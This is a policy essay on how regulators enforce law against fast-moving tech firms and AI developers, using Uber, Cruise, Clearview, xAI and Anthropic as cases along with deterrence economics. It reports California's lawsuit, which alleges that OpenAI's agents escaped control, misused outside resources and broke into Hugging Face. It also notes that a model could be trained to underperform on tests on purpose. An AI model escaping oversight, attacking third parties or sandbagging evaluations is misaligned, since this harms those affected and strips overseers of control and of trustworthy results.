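*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes the strategy in detail and defines a regulatory entrepreneur as a company that enters a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Tesla, for example, wanted to sell cars directly to drivers when many states required manufacturers to use franchised dealers, so it needed those states to change their laws. Carmakers that lobby against fuel-economy standards don't count, because their business was legal to begin with. The law need not formally change, since a regulator's credible promise not to enforce it also gives the company what it wanted.

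Such a company usually starts with the most favourable reading of the law it can find. It may say that legislators can't have had its product in mind, because the product did not exist. Then it tries to grow "too big to ban". Uber at times cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. This lost money, but it created a large group of voters who would object if a mayor took the service away. Barry and Pollman also quote Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, who thought Airbnb would become a viable global business before its opponents could react, pass regulations and enforce them.

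People can easily overestimate how often this works because they remember the companies that survived. Barry and Pollman also mention Napster, which went bankrupt after it gave up trying to comply with an injunction, and a group that spent over $20 million on a failed attempt to legalise marijuana in Ohio.

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), law professor Gary Marchant argued that law falls behind technology for two reasons. Legislators write statutes for the technology they know, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. He called the result the pacing problem.

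David Collingridge had described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A faster legislature would narrow Marchant's gap but would not escape Collingridge's dilemma, because it still would not know what to prohibit. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes show up early and are easy to fix, whereas a regulatory entrepreneur tries to make them hard to fix.

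### The case for letting companies go first

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, defended the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that governments should generally allow experiments with new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should have to show that it will do serious harm. Nobody can list in advance the useful things a precautionary rule would prevent, so those losses are easy to overlook. He thought most harms could be dealt with later, through lawsuits, consumer protection law, competition and people getting used to new things. His main example was the commercial internet, which American governments largely left alone in the 1990s. He accepted restrictions in advance where a harm is likely, immediate, and irreversible or catastrophic.

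That exception leaves much undecided for frontier AI, because people who want to slow it down mostly argue that its worst harms would be irreversible. They and Thierer could agree on his principle and still disagree about how likely those harms are. His defence also depends on remedies arriving in time to help and on courts producing sensible rules. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, doubts the second point. In CyberScoop's *Critics warn America’s ‘move fast’ AI strategy could cost it the global*, she predicted that lawsuits would shape liability for AI and warned that "bad facts make bad law". When a court decides an unusual case, its precedent also applies to people whose circumstances are different.

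In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues more narrowly that early AI rules aim at the wrong thing. Early drafts of the EU AI Act covered finished systems in particular uses. When general-purpose models became dominant, lawmakers added thresholds for training compute and duties that developers must meet before release. These also fitted badly once developers turned to reasoning models, the shift Caputo described, and began updating models continually after release. Leicht thinks California's vetoed SB 1047 would have had the same problem.

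He also mostly doubts that regulators could see such shifts coming. They can watch where companies install chips, but the same chips serve many purposes, so nobody could have predicted reasoning models by counting them. Effects on jobs or growth are more reliable evidence, but they may appear only after a sudden jump in ability. He is wary of laws that take effect once a model passes some test, because a developer could train a model to score badly on purpose.

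Leicht still supports some government action. He opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, and he favors disclosure duties, whistleblower protection and outside testing, which make sense whichever technical approach succeeds. He also concedes that by the time regulators are sure an approach deserves attention, it may be too late, which is Collingridge's dilemma. So his argument supports caution in writing detailed AI rules, but it gives companies no reason to ignore existing ones. The disputes below all involve established law on transport licensing, road safety, data protection, air pollution and copyright.

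### Uber

Barry and Pollman recount that Uber launched in San Francisco in 2010 and reportedly ignored a demand from transit regulators there to stop. Three years later, California's Public Utilities Commission created a legal category for ride-hailing companies, which gave Uber the legal basis it needed.

In 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed riders a 25-minute wait for a car and sent them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. By August 2018, the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000, and the city council froze most new licences for them but left the existing cars on the road. That fits the argument well, since growth had protected what Uber already had.

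Uber kept UberPop, a service using drivers without professional licences, running in Paris after a new transport law made it illegal. The company paid the drivers' fines, which it could treat as a business expense, but it suspended the service within days of police taking two of its executives into custody in June 2015.

In some cities Uber hid from officials instead. The New York Times revealed in March 2017 that Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify likely enforcement officers from clues such as repeated use of the app near government offices and credit cards linked to police credit unions. The app then showed these people cars that did not exist, or no cars at all. Uber used Greyball in Portland, Oregon, in late 2014, when inspectors were trying to catch drivers working without permits. Portland sued, and Uber withdrew within weeks. By April 2015 the city had written rules that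 let Uber return, and officials learned about Greyball only two years later. Neither openly ignoring San Francisco's demand nor secretly evading Portland's inspectors kept Uber out of the market for long.

London had more power over Uber than most cities, because a private-hire operator there needs a licence that the regulator, Transport for London, can refuse to renew. It refused in September 2017, citing how Uber reported serious crimes, checked its drivers and had explained Greyball. More than half a million people signed Uber's petition within days. Uber appealed and could legally keep operating until a court decided. By the hearing in June 2018, it had changed its managers and procedures and accepted that the refusal had been right, and the magistrate gave it a 15-month licence. Transport for London refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had used other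 people's accounts for at least 14,000 trips. Uber appealed again, won an 18-month licence in September 2020, and received a 30-month licence in March 2022.

Uber's service stayed online throughout the four-and-a-half-year dispute, and the company won the right to keep operating. The regulator still got its way on many of the conditions, including how Uber reports crimes to the police. Short licences helped the regulator because Uber had to prove itself again each time.

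### Cruise

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, to charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from city officials. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

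The state's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

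California's regulator clearly prevailed within weeks. It needed no new law, because it already required the company to have a permit to drive on public roads. The premise that law is slow applies to making new rules or proving that someone broke an old one, not to withdrawing a permit that a company needs every day.

The department's suspension was only one reason for Cruise's end. General Motors said that building up the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market, and Cruise had damaged its own standing by how it handled the video. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and continued to expand, so the suspension helped remove one company without obviously slowing the technology.

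### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them. In 2022, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million and told it to stop collecting or using their residents' data. The French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied. The Dutch authority also told Clearview to stop, and announced a €30.5 million fine in September 2024.

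Clearview did not pay. It said that EU law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU, and it called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The authorities had a good legal answer, because EU data-protection law also covers foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU, but they had no bank account to seize or licence to revoke. The Dutch authority said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. By the end of 2025, more than three and a half years after the Italian fine, no European authority had announced that it had collected any money.

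Distance, rather than growth, protected Clearview in Europe, where hardly anyone would have protested on its behalf. The company was easier to reach in the United States, where it settled a case under Illinois' biometric privacy law in 2022 by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies nationwide. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of other privacy claims that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million, because the company did not have enough cash to pay them. European authorities kept Clearview from building an open business in Europe, but they did not get their residents' faces removed from its database.

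### xAI's gas turbines

xAI, which SpaceX now owns, needed electricity for Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before the local grid supplied it. It put gas turbines on trailers just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In its court complaint, the civil rights organisation NAACP (2026) alleged that xAI installed and began running 27 of them between August and December 2025 without the air permits that federal law requires.

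xAI had an argument, and at first it had a regulator on its side. Stationary sources of pollution need permits, and the company said its turbines were mobile. Wittenberg (2026), in *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power*, reported its view that such machines need none unless they operate for a year. Mississippi's environmental agency had told xAI in July 2025 that temporary, mobile sources were exempt from state permitting, according to Tech Policy Press' *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom*. The NAACP answered that a 200,000-pound machine wired to transformers and connected to gas pipes isn't mobile. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency also said that such turbines need permits. Thermal drone footage showed some still running nearly two weeks later, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants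 Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by the NAACP's own lawyers. After January, xAI could still say that a court might disagree with the agency, but it could not say that nobody had warned it.

The state then issued xAI a permit for 41 permanent turbines on 10 March, only three weeks after a contentious public hearing, according to the timeline in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which also represents the NAACP. *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) notes that the decision came one week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House. The timing alone does not show that the meeting caused the decision.

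The NAACP sued in April, seeking penalties of up to $124,400 a day, and in May it asked the court to halt the turbines while the case continued. xAI kept adding turbines, and state regulators' emails showed 59 without permits by July (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). At the end of that month, the company agreed with the state to remove all 69 of its temporary turbines within a year (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*).

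The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June, backed by Mississippi's governor and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The department argued that shutting off the turbines would threaten national security, because the armed forces use software derived from Grok, xAI's model. This is a variant of "too big to ban" in which the government itself is the customer that would lose the product.

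Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's motion on 19 October and wrote that the court did not consider the national security concerns relevant, as Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports. On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion in a 28-page opinion, finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The ruling lets the case continue but imposes no penalty. Nearly six months after the NAACP asked for a halt, the court had still not ruled on that request.

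Since then xAI has had mostly good news. In November, Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal against the judge's refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). Colossus 2 also now has a grid connection, which Elon Musk says will supply almost a gigawatt, although the utility has not confirmed the figure (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*).

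There is no sign that the dispute slowed xAI. Colossus 2 began operating in January 2026, two months before the state issued any permit for the site and about eleven months before the grid connection. If xAI had waited for the permit before building, the data centre would have opened later, perhaps by most of a year. Other sources of power might have shortened the wait, so eleven months is closer to an upper limit on the time xAI gained than a firm estimate. Opening early gave xAI more computing power sooner, but whether it also sped up progress in frontier AI capabilities depends on whether xAI's models were, or became, the best in existence.

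The delay in court also weakened the remedy. In the spring, an order to switch off the turbines might have forced the data centre to pause. Now that the data centre has a grid connection, and xAI has promised to remove the turbines anyway, the same order would probably affect the company much less.

### Training on pirated books

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Three authors sued in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that a developer may train on books it has bought, but that building a library of pirated copies, as Anthropic had done, was not fair use. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) traces the settlement to that ruling. Lawyers had disagreed about whether training was fair use, but downloading books from a pirate site was much harder to defend.

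Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a book piracy lawsuit. The fund covers about 500,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, and the last of four instalments is due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. Pawlak (2026) reported in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* that a new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the deal sets no precedent for other developers.

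The settlement gave the authors the largest copyright recovery on record, but it did not visibly slow Anthropic. The company had to destroy its pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain a model. It could also afford the payment, having announced a $13 billion funding round three days before it announced the settlement. Judge Alsup's ruling also left a lawful way to get the same material, which was to buy printed books and scan them. Anthropic had begun doing this in bulk in 2024. So the main effect of the case was to give developers a strong reason to buy their books.

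Anthropic benefited mainly from taking the books while it was small and not paying for them until it was rich. In 2021 it was a new company, and buying and scanning millions of books would have taken months and money away from research. The payment compensated authors (or will, once the appeals end), but it could not put Anthropic back where it would have been if it had bought the books from the start.

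A harsher remedy was legally conceivable. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. But Everalbum was small. If a court ordered a frontier developer to delete its main model, every business that had built on it would have a reason to object, much as Uber's riders did.

### What separated the wins from the losses

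| Case | Could officials stop the conduct at once? | Did they have assets or people within reach? | Who wanted the company to continue? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, London | No; Uber kept operating while it appealed | Yes | Many riders and drivers | Uber stayed, on stricter terms |
| Cruise, California | Yes; they suspended its permits immediately | Yes | Few people after the crash | Regulator prevailed |
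| Clearview, EU | No | No | Police in the United States | No fine known to be collected |
| xAI, Mississippi | Only if the court granted an injunction | Yes | State and federal governments | Case still open; data centre running |
| Anthropic, books | In theory, by a court order | Yes | Customers, though nobody tested this | Authors won money; development continued |

A licence helps a regulator only if losing it stops the company. London and California could both withdraw permission, but Uber could keep operating in London during its appeals, while Cruise could not operate in California during its suspension. A company with assets within legal reach can be made to pay, as Anthropic's settlement and Clearview's American cases show, but payment does not by itself stop what the company is doing. Popularity helps a company most when officials must choose between accepting its service and visibly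 taking it away from people. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) likewise treats being well-funded, scalable and highly connected as advantages, and the leading AI developers are all three.

Frontier developers own or rent huge data centres, employ thousands of people and earn revenue in the places that regulate them, so they mostly can't avoid penalties as Clearview did. American courts can make them pay, and so can European authorities as long as the developers want European customers.

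None of the AI laws described earlier requires developers to have a licence to train or release a model. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could stop Cruise's cars the same day because the cars needed its permission to be on the road. No American agency can withdraw a similar permission from an AI developer whose test goes wrong. A state attorney general has to bring a case and persuade a judge, and xAI's dispute shows how much a developer can do in the meantime.

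Public support is harder to judge. Many people use chatbots and would complain if a government took one away, so popularity probably protects models that are already on sale. It does much less to protect a model nobody outside the company has used. Uber could show New Yorkers a 25-minute wait, but a developer can't easily show customers what they would lose if its next training run started six months late. If that is right, a limit on future development would be politically easier to impose than a ban on an existing product. Developers might still defeat it through ordinary lobbying. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that within fifteen months he was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision.

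Uber needed lasting legal permission because it had to pick up passengers every day, and regulators could keep taking action against it. But a developer that breaks a rule to train a model may need only a few months. It then has the model, and a later fine or judgment does not remove what the model learned. Barry and Pollman's account of companies that set out to change the law therefore fits AI developers only loosely. xAI, for example, needed its turbines to run only until it had another source of power, so it did not need Mississippi to rewrite its air-quality rules.

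Frontier developers need permission for their buildings and electricity, which is the closest thing they have to Cruise's permit. Local and state officials can refuse it before construction starts, when refusing is still easy. They may have more reason to refuse now, because voters rejected data-centre projects across the United States on 3 November 2026 (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). About a week before the vote, Musk had announced two more data centres at the Southaven site.

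## When a penalty outweighs the gain from speed

The threat of a fine may prevent a breach if the developer expects breaking the rule to cost more than it brings in, but a fine imposed afterward can't undo a training run. By the formula economists use to judge deterrence, most fines in current AI laws are too small to stop a developer that has much to gain from speed.

### The deterrence condition

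The formula goes back to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that paper, assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. For a company that cares only about its average result, this becomes a comparison of two sums of money. If the company would gain G from a breach, and would have to pay a fine F with probability p, the fine deters the breach when

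p × F > G.

A $100 million fine that a company has a one-in-five chance of paying deters breaches worth less than $20 million to it.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain that if an offence does harm h and the probability of a fine is fixed at p, the best fine is h/p. If a breach costs other people $50 million and one breach in four leads to a fine, the fine should be $200 million. The company then expects to pay $50 million, so it goes ahead only if it gains more than everyone else loses, and the theory accepts such breaches.

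In the formula, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the fine. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly thought a change in the chance of conviction mattered more than a change in the punishment, and that none of the prominent theories explained why. One explanation is that managers treat a small chance of disaster as no chance at all.

Unclear law weakens a fine further because officials make mistakes in applying it. Suppose officials investigate a company with probability p, whether or not it broke the rule. They wrongly clear a guilty company with probability a, and wrongly fine an innocent one with probability b. If the fine is F, breaking the rule adds only p × (1 − a − b) × F to what the company expects to pay. Wrongful fines weaken deterrence because a company that may pay even if it obeys has less reason to obey. Both mistakes are likely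 in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the company and its critics read the same document differently.

### What the ceilings come to

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of a year's revenue is about 11 days' worth. If a developer thinks it has a 50% chance of paying the full 3%, the fine deters only breaches that would gain it less than about 5.5 days' revenue. If 50% is instead the chance of an investigation, and officials wrongly clear 20% of guilty developers and wrongly fine 10% of innocent ones, the threshold drops to about 3.8 days' revenue.

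California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whatever the developer's size. With the same 50% chance, that deters only violations that gain the developer less than $500,000, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 13 minutes. The maximum European fine for that developer would be $600 million, so California's attorney general would have to prove 600 separate violations to match it. New York caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

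These sums compare a fine with revenue, but a company's gain from a breach is the extra profit. Suppose a developer skips a required assessment and releases a model a month early. Its revenue that month is 10% higher than it would have been, and half of the increase is profit. It gains 30 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5 days' revenue, so a 50% chance of the full European fine is enough to deter it. But if the early release wins customers who stay, and revenue is 5% higher for a whole year, the developer gains 365 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about nine days' revenue, and a 50% chance of the fine no longer deters it.

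Profit can also understate the gain, because investors in AI developers are mostly paying for future earnings. If investors valued the developer in the example at $500 billion, a 0.12% increase in its valuation would offset the largest possible European fine, and a reputation for being ahead is probably worth more than that.

Deterrence is stronger than the formula implies because a breach can have consequences beyond the fine. Business customers may leave a supplier that broke a safety law, staff may resign, and an official finding may help private claimants. These losses could easily exceed the fine, but nobody has measured them for a frontier developer. They also depend on the public learning of the breach, so they are smallest where the chance of detection is already low.

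A legislature can penalize a dangerous act or the harm that follows from it. For catastrophic risks this choice matters a great deal, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a careless test has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A fine for the damage would have to be about $1 trillion, more than any developer could pay. A fine for running the test carelessly would need to be only $1 billion, provided officials always noticed. Polinsky and Shavell count limited assets as a reason to prefer penalties on acts, but they warn that an act's expected harm may be hard to calculate. This is a serious problem for AI, since experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude.

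Another of their arguments bears directly on pace. When the law requires only that a company take care, a careful company doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it has no reason to do less of the risky activity. Similarly, a careful driver who never pays for accidents will drive too many miles. Strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, so it has a reason both to take care and to do less. Even if the states enforced their AI laws perfectly, a developer that complied could run as many experiments as it liked.

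### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. It is the first state suit specifically about the company's alleged cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53, but not SB 53 itself.

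Under the first law, the state claims that OpenAI misled its customers and the public when it assured them that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 imposes a similar duty to comply with a published safety framework.

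The nuisance claim is less common. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* defines a public nuisance as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. The state is objecting to the testing itself, but its claim depends heavily on harm that has not happened yet. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed only five datasets of customer content and had not affected its other public models and datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

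OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. A shared problem is a poor defence if OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate, but singling out one company matters more for the pace of development, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to go on testing as before. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but in November he sued only OpenAI.

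California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation it proves. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 losses of control that the complaint mentions, the total would be about $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 11 minutes.

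The total could be far higher, since nobody knows how the court would count violations. At the same rate, counting each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack would bring the total to $88 million, and counting a million misled customers would bring it to $5 billion. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. The state therefore has a financial reason to stress what OpenAI told the public, even though the testing was more dangerous.

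Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. In principle, this is a better deterrent than a fixed penalty because it removes the gain that the penalty would have to outweigh. But the court would have to decide how much OpenAI earned from the tests, and the main model in the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI never sold.

An injunction, a court order to change how OpenAI works, would probably matter more than any of these payments. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it would force the company to put in monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two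 hours until human reviewers stepped in. A judge could order OpenAI not to start such a run until it had a system that automatically stopped the run if an agent escaped. If building the system took three weeks, OpenAI would lose three weeks of those runs, however much money it had.

The penalties for breaching an injunction are also modest. California law sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional breach of an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law and counts each day of a continuing breach separately, for a maximum of about $2.2 million a year. An injunction gets its force instead from the court's power to hold the people responsible in contempt, and from the trouble a company would have explaining open defiance of a judge to investors and government customers.

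Injunctions and abatement orders can take a long time. In a lead-paint nuisance case that began in 2000, a California trial court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove the hazard from homes. An appeals court narrowed the order in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial, but the NAACP waited almost six months without a decision on its request for one against xAI's turbines. Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but no court has ruled on California's claims against the company.

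Florida had asked for more in June, in a suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on the public. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The complaint by the Florida Office of the Attorney General also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for the harm. A fine on a company mostly falls on its shareholders, who don't decide when to run a test. Personal liability falls on an executive who can make that decision, although the company may be able to reimburse part of what the executive pays.

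### How companies responded to Europe's privacy law

There is better evidence on privacy law than on AI law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Authorities have rarely imposed them. According to noyb, a privacy group that brings many complaints itself, only 1.3% of cases before European data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. If a company had a 1.3% chance of paying the 4% maximum, its expected fine would be about four and a half hours' revenue. The rate suggests that most businesses had little to fear, but it is no guide to the risk for a giant company, since many of the cases were minor complaints.

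European firms still cut their use of data after the GDPR took effect. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) used records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones before and after the change. Relative to the American firms, the European firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15%. The study estimated that the law raised the cost of data by about 20% on average. This is the clearest evidence that a rule can reduce the use of an input even when fines are rare.

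*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Most apps were available worldwide, so the study had no clean comparison group of apps outside the law and relied largely on timing. Its economic model estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run.

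Investment seems to have fallen as well. In a 2018 working paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman found that weekly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States after the law took effect. Some investors may have moved their money from European start-ups to American ones, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the fall.

Companies responded strongly to fines they were unlikely to pay, partly because many could not tell what the law required. A small app maker may have preferred to leave rather than hire a lawyer. Business customers also demanded proof of compliance from their suppliers. Neither explanation fits frontier developers well, because they have plenty of lawyers and their customers have few alternatives.

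A study of websites supports the view of Becker's judges. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most. The law and the maximum fine were the same in every category, so the drop probably lasted in advertising because websites thought enforcement was more likely there. Websites also tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so Google and Facebook gained market share at first.

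### Facebook's $5 billion and Volkswagen's software

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, one of the largest fines ever imposed on a technology company, for breaking an order not to mislead users about the privacy of their data. It had accepted the order in a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The fine was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, or 33 days' worth, which is three times the European ceiling on fines for AI models. Facebook's share price rose the day newspapers first reported the amount, presumably because investors had feared worse, and its revenue more than doubled between 2018 and 2021.

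The settlement also came with a new order that required Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, let an outside assessor check its work, and have Mark Zuckerberg certify compliance every quarter. By early 2025 Meta, as the company is now called, said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. Meta's figure exceeds the fine, but it may include work the company would have done anyway.

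The review also took time, so it affected how quickly Meta could release products. In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to use AI for up to 90% of its product risk assessments, many of which human reviewers had been doing. Product teams would often get an instant decision. A required review therefore slows a company only while the review is slow, and a company under such an order has a strong incentive to speed it up.

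In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had also broken the new order, for instance by misleading parents about whom their children could talk to in a messaging app. The agency proposed to bar Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme fully complied, so a breach would have delayed the company's releases. Meta disputed the allegations and challenged the agency's power to change the order.

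Volkswagen broke the law despite the threat of a large fine. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The maximum civil penalty under American law was $37,500 per car, and the first official notice covered about 482,000 cars, so Volkswagen risked a fine of roughly $18 billion. If its managers had put the chance of discovery at 2%, the expected penalty would have been about $360 million, or $750 per car. Nobody knows what chance they assumed, but the fraud lasted about seven years.

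The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, exposed Volkswagen's cheating almost by accident. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on ordinary roads, and two Volkswagens emitted far more than they had in official tests. Regulators then questioned the company for more than a year. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and admitted the cheating only in September 2015, when officials made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models for sale without a proper explanation. The scandal has since cost the company more than €30 billion, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison.

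The engineers could catch Volkswagen because anyone can get a car and drive it, but outsiders can't do the same with a model that a developer keeps on its own servers. Outside researchers might show that a released model behaves worse than its maker claimed, but to learn how a developer tests and uses an unreleased model, officials need whistleblowers, records or inspections. Officials are therefore least likely to detect the conduct that most affects the pace of capabilities. Raising the fine is a weak remedy, because if the chance of detection is 2%, the fine would have to be 50 times the gain to offset it.

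### A ladder of sanctions

If a regulator can only fine a company, the fine may be too small for a serious breach and too harsh for an honest mistake. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate if the company does not cooperate. The regulator first sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then a criminal penalty, then suspends the company's licence and finally withdraws it. When the company cooperates again, the regulator moves back down.

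Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the bottom. A company gives in to persuasion if it believes that the regulator could and would go further. If the strongest sanction is mild, the company can resist at little risk. If the only strong sanction is drastic, such as closing a business that many people depend on, the regulator may never dare to use it, and the company knows that.

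| Step | European Commission, under the AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| Get information | Formal request, and access to the model for evaluation | Subpoena |
| Settle by agreement | Can make a developer's commitments binding | Settlement, usually with a court's approval |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53; $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law |
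| Order changes | Can require a developer to reduce a model's risks | Injunction, if a judge agrees |
| Take a model off the market | Can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | No power without a court |
| Suspend a licence | No licence exists | No licence exists |

The Commission has more enforcement options than California and can use most of them without going to court first, although a developer can appeal to the EU courts. But the stronger options still depend on fines, because if a developer ignored an order to withdraw a model, the AI Act's own penalty would be another fine of up to 3% of turnover. Withdrawal would also affect only the pace of releases, not research outside Europe.

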